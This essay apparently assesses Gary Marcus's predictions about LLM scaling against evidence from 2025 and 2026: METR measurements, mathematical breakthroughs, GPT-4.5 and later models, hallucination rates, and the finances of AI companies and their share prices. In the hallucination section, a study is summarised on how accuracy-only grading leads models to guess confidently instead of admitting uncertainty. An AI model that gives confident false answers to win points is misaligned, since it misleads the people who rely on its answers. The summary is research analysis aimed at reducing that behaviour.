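The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with numbers attached and asking them to keep a running total. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make new mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but letting them reason did. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one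 go, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Marcus had compared running an LLM for longer to drying dishes with a soaked towel, but on this task longer runs removed most of the errors.

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR guessed that AI's help with the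 research caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Even by the lowest of these estimates, progress was faster than in a period that began before Orion.

A small METR experiment suggests that newer models make a noticeable difference to people's work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a model only four months older. The pilot tested a single task, but its results and the test scores together contradict most of Marcus's claim about progress.

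### Closed domains and open-ended work

Marcus's guess about closed domains has held up much better. The most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics, his own example. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months of mostly AI-driven work, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Marcus was right about where reasoning models would do best, but his post didn't suggest they would do this well.

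The proofs also bear on the neurosymbolic argument, because many of them have versions that a proof checker, which is a symbolic program, can check line by line. But OpenAI says its models found their proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026 and translated it into the checking language Lean the next day, so in that case the checker confirmed a proof that the language models had already found.

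The evidence of faster progress is weaker outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures and finds that progress on three of them sped up with reasoning models. Those three are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. The fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

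Work that depends on judgement is harder still for models. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

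Software falls in between, since a test can show that code runs but not that anyone wants the program. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Some of that gap probably exists because people still have to review the code and decide what to build.

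Progress in forecasting is hard to reconcile with Marcus's explanation, which implies that reasoning models should have improved little at it, because developers cannot generate reliable data about future events. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat the best bots by 20 points a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Forecasting questions eventually have definite answers, which makes them easier to score than philosophical arguments, but they are far less self-contained than the problems in a mathematics exam.

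## Larger pretraining runs, reliability and finances since 2024

### Orion's release as GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as the company's largest model yet. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so it was a fairly clean test of what a bigger pretraining run could do. OpenAI published GPT-4.5's scores beside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model released about a month earlier.

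| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on all four tests, but it scored far below o3-mini, a much cheaper model, in mathematics and coding. GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, because small models don't hold many facts and o3-mini could not work out a fact such as a date of birth by reasoning. The larger pretraining run had mostly added knowledge, while reinforcement learning was a better way to add skill at problems with checkable answers.

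Marcus called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger", and its high price made his criticism more persuasive. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. Within two months, OpenAI said it would stop offering the model to developers in July because the cheaper GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks.

How big a jump should anyone have expected? OpenAI did not publish the model's compute. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had left the company, wrote at the launch that each half-step in GPT's version number had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. On the scaling law's logarithmic scale, that is half of a hundredfold step:

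log 10 / log 100 = 1/2

If GPT-4 used 70 times GPT-3's compute, as Ord estimated, the fraction is about 0.54. Testers who hoped for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were therefore hoping for nearly twice the improvement the law predicted. Karpathy thought the fair comparison was the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which he remembered as a slight improvement in everything, hard to demonstrate with any single example. He then asked his followers on X to compare answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts, and they preferred GPT-4's answers on four.

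OpenAI's staff said that the scaling law had held. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the newsletter Big Technology that GPT-4.5 performed as projections from earlier models had predicted for the next order of magnitude in scale. In a recorded discussion that OpenAI released in April, people who had trained the model said the same about its loss, and added that data was replacing compute as the bottleneck. Outsiders cannot verify this because OpenAI still published no loss curve, and the company had an incentive to report success because it was raising money for larger models. However, the account is specific and consistent with the scores.

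If it is true, Marcus was wrong to tell TIME that the systems were not meeting the scaling laws' predictions. But he was right that few people thought the improvement was worth the price, which matters more to a customer.

### GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the models of 2026

Marcus's next exhibit was Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (2025), he quoted the machine-learning writer Andriy Burkov, who said that 30 trillion training tokens and 2 trillion parameters had not made a non-reasoning model better than smaller reasoning models, and that "Model and data size scaling are over." This is the GPT-4.5 result again, and it has the same weakness as evidence. It compares two training methods. To test scaling, one would compare a large model with a smaller one trained in the same way. (The 2-trillion-parameter Llama was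 also still in training. Meta had only previewed it.)

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, written shortly afterwards, he said that Altman had "wildly overpromised" and noted that some customers wanted the old models back. He enjoyed that the press had begun to treat him as having been right. He also quoted the computer scientist Cal Newport, who compared post-training to souping up a Toyota Camry, which no amount of tweaking will turn into a Ferrari. That comparison looks poor given the models' mathematical results in 2026.

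GPT-5 probably did not have a larger pretraining run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5, because post-training a smaller model gave better results for the money. GPT-5's price of $1.25 per million input tokens, a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's, also suggests this. So GPT-5 could not show what another tenfold increase in pretraining would have done.

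Marcus could fairly argue that this supports his claim, since OpenAI had more chips than almost any other company and could see its own loss curves, yet chose not to make its flagship model bigger. Epoch AI interpreted the decision as temporary. It argued that post-training was so new that early spending on it produced large gains, and that larger pretraining runs would make sense again once that spending had caught up. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

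The best evidence against the pretraining claim came from Google. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote on X that the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He credited better pretraining and post-training, and saw "no walls in sight". Vinyals had a product to promote, and Google did not publish figures showing whether the pretraining improvement came from more compute, cleaner data or a better design. His statement therefore counts against the view that pretraining is exhausted, but not against the narrower claim about pure scaling.

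A week later Sutskever gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a longer version of what he had told Reuters in 2024. He dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and said the field was returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. Many people took this as agreement with Marcus. Sutskever then added on X that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements and would not stall, though something important would still be missing. That last point is close to Marcus's view, but the prediction of continued improvement contradicts the claim that "we are stuck".

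In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, written after the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December, Marcus declared that the field had accepted his critique. By then he was mostly defending a different claim, that scaling would never get "all the way to AGI". He had held that view since 2022, and many researchers shared it. But a model could follow the scaling law exactly and improve with every run without ever reaching general intelligence, so agreement that scaling won't produce AGI is not evidence that returns fell short in 2024.

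The effect of larger pretraining runs is harder to judge for the frontier models of 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI report scores for the finished model, and a higher score could come from any stage of training. Costs have certainly risen. Marcus passed on a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, whereas Altman had put GPT-4 at more than $100 million, though the figure for a whole family may cover much besides pretraining. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also made $895.4 billion of compute commitments. These suggest that the company, which can see its own loss curves, expects more computing power to be worth the money. The total does not separate spending on pretraining from spending on reinforcement learning or answering customers.

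### Fewer false statements without a cure

SimpleQA, a test OpenAI published in October 2024, allows a rough comparison of hallucination rates before and after Marcus's claim. Each question has one short answer, and OpenAI chose questions that GPT-4 models tended to get wrong, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o hallucinated on 61.8 percent of them and GPT-4.5 on 37.1 percent. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1 percent correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test, without looking anything up. Google's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the same version was 34.9 percent. The best score had nearly doubled in about a year, but newer models did not always score higher.

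For a while, reliability got worse with reasoning models. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, o1 hallucinated 16 percent of the time and o3, its much stronger successor, 33 percent. This fitted Marcus's argument and contradicted the expectation that models would make fewer false statements as they became more capable. GPT-5 reversed the trend. OpenAI said that GPT-5's answers, when it reasoned first and could search the web, were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error.

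Much of the improvement can come from teaching a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model knew slightly less and made about a third as many errors. On an ordinary accuracy table it would rank second.

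Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that this kind of table is a large part of the problem. Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing earns p on average and honesty earns zero, so a model trained to do well on such tests will always guess. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The average gain from guessing becomes

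p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 percent, each mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80 percent sure should keep quiet.

The same paper gives a reason why more text will not remove the errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the argument goes, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is a mathematical version of what Marcus had said for years about systems that rely on the statistics of language. Kalai and colleagues were more hopeful, because a model that can decline to answer doesn't have to hallucinate.

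This approach is in one sense the "principled solution" Marcus said was missing, because it identifies a cause and changes the incentive. But it depends on the model's confidence estimates being accurate, and nothing inside the model checks the answer against an explicit record of facts, which is what Marcus asked for. Developers had also not fully adopted it. In November 2025, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced a test that penalises wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53 percent. On 88 percent of the questions it failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, which is about 41 wrong answers per hundred questions overall.

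All of these figures are at least a year old, and models have since improved much on other tests, so the figures are better evidence of the pattern of errors than of how often today's models make them. The closest thing to a guarantee of correctness is the proof checker in mathematics, and legal briefs and biographies have no equivalent.

By November 2026 Marcus had softened his position somewhat. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He took studies that found little return on companies' AI spending as confirmation that the models were unreliable. The studies are weak evidence of unreliability, because a company can also see no return when its staff have not changed how they work or when it bought the wrong product.

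### Prices, profits and the lead

Marcus predicted a price war, and prices did fall steeply. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at its launch in 2023, and GPT-5, a far better model, cost $1.25. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Marcus was wrong to expect that falling prices would also hold revenue down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. Customers used far more tokens as prices fell, partly because reasoning models and agents need so many.

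Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term compute, Rijo reported. The loss was small, a little over 3 cents per dollar of revenue. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) reported that the company lost $42 billion in 2025 while its revenue grew twelvefold, although a yearly loss can include items that an operating loss leaves out. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's CEO Exit Reshapes the AI Trade* (2026) put OpenAI's operating margin at minus 109 percent, meaning that the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

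Marcus dismissed Anthropic's one profitable quarter as a product of frenzied use and "heavy subsidies from Musk". Even without that explanation, his forecast that "profits will be elusive" has held up well for the companies that build the models. Investors who disagree are betting that the losses pay for growth, as they did at many technology companies that later made money. Anthropic's second quarter shows that a profit is possible at this scale, but the cost of chips was enough to end that profitability in the third.

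Marcus suggested that even Nvidia, which sells the chips, might suffer. Instead, its quarterly revenue rose from $35.1 billion in the autumn of 2024 to $115.8 billion in the autumn of 2026. The second figure is from Revell (2026), *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we've got this' as company looks to future*.

Marcus has been right that no company would hold a lasting technical lead. No model since GPT-4 has stayed ahead for long, and OpenAI, which he had warned would lose its advantage, has shared the top of the rankings with Anthropic and Google. He inferred that no company would therefore have much of a business, but customers do not switch every time a rival's score goes up, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached valuations above a trillion dollars while repeatedly overtaking each other. The lack of a lasting technical lead seems to have hurt their margins much more than their sales.

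### A bubble that did not burst quickly

In April 2025, when Nvidia's shares had fallen by about a third since January, Marcus wrote that the bubble "might possibly finally be deflating". The share price then more than doubled. His timing was better with Oracle, which sells computing power to OpenAI. In September 2025 he called the excitement over the two companies' deal "peak bubble", and he noted in *Game over, man?* (2026) that Oracle's shares were down around 61 percent by mid-November 2026.

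In his post of 13 November 2026, Marcus admitted that valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected", but argued that the end had probably come. He listed six-month falls of 29 percent for Nvidia, 35 percent for Oracle and 54 percent for CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia's chips. He added that Anthropic, which was about to go public, would be lucky to get a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

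News reports from the following weeks support the direction of these market falls and most of their scale. Nvidia dropped 12.75 percent in the five trading days to 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose over the same days, which is hard to reconcile with a post Marcus reproduced about a trillion dollars vanishing in 40 minutes. The wider market fell a week later, on 20 November, when Nvidia lost another 14 percent, CoreWeave 12 percent and the Nasdaq more than 5 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). By 4 December Oracle was at its lowest for more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

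Anthropic's share sale went better than Marcus had feared, but its valuation was slightly worse. He had doubted that a speculative offering would find enough buyers in the middle of a crash. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November at $83 a share, the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* that the shares closed that day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion. They fell to about $89 the next day, still above the offer price.

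Nvidia's market value was $3.65 trillion on 7 November 2024, two days before Marcus published *CONFIRMED*, according to NDTV's *Nvidia Surpasses $3.6 Trillion Market Value After Donald Trump Wins US Elections* (2024). On 4 December 2026 its shares closed at $138.81, 42 percent below their high for the year, according to *Nvidia's 10-Q is due Wednesday; stock is 42% below its high* (Ivanov, 2026). That price implies a market value of about $3.35 trillion, since a Chinese market report from earlier that day, 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), put the company at $3.30 trillion with the shares at $136.81.

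| | November 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's market value | $3.65 trillion | about $3.35 trillion |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | $35.1 billion | $115.8 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $157 billion | $1.25 trillion |

An investor who sold Nvidia shares when Marcus made his claim in November 2024 would have missed only dividends by now, but one who waited until the peak on 6 October 2026 would have gained almost 60 percent. Marcus's "may burst quickly" was therefore wrong by almost two years. Nvidia's revenue has more than tripled since his claim while its market value has fallen, so investors now pay far less for each dollar of its sales. They either expect those sales to fall or no longer trust the company.

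There are good reasons for the distrust, but they have little to do with language models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over undisclosed relationships, including one with a person US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, and later returned. Regulators were looking into the company's accounting and prosecutors into chip smuggling. On 4 December Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing and said its senior leaders had "failed to set an appropriate tone", according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days, which tends to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future.

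Marcus treated the scandal as the trigger for the selling and the economics as its cause. He argued that Nvidia had been financing many of the companies that buy its chips, so if the new management stopped lending, those customers would run short of money and Nvidia's own sales would shrink. This is plausible whatever brought the old management down. But some of the early selling looked like a move out of Nvidia and into its rivals. 24/7 Wall St. described heavy buying of AMD, a competing chipmaker, near record highs on 12 November. AMD then fell with everything else on 20 November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that AI shares were recovering by 1 December, but they dropped again three days later.

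The news of 4 December included a Wall Street Journal report, noted by The Straits Times, that OpenAI was falling behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Other AI shares fell on the story, which bears on Marcus's argument more directly than anything about Huang. OpenAI could miss an ambitious target and still be growing fast, but its costs are twice its revenue, so it needs that growth more than most companies do.
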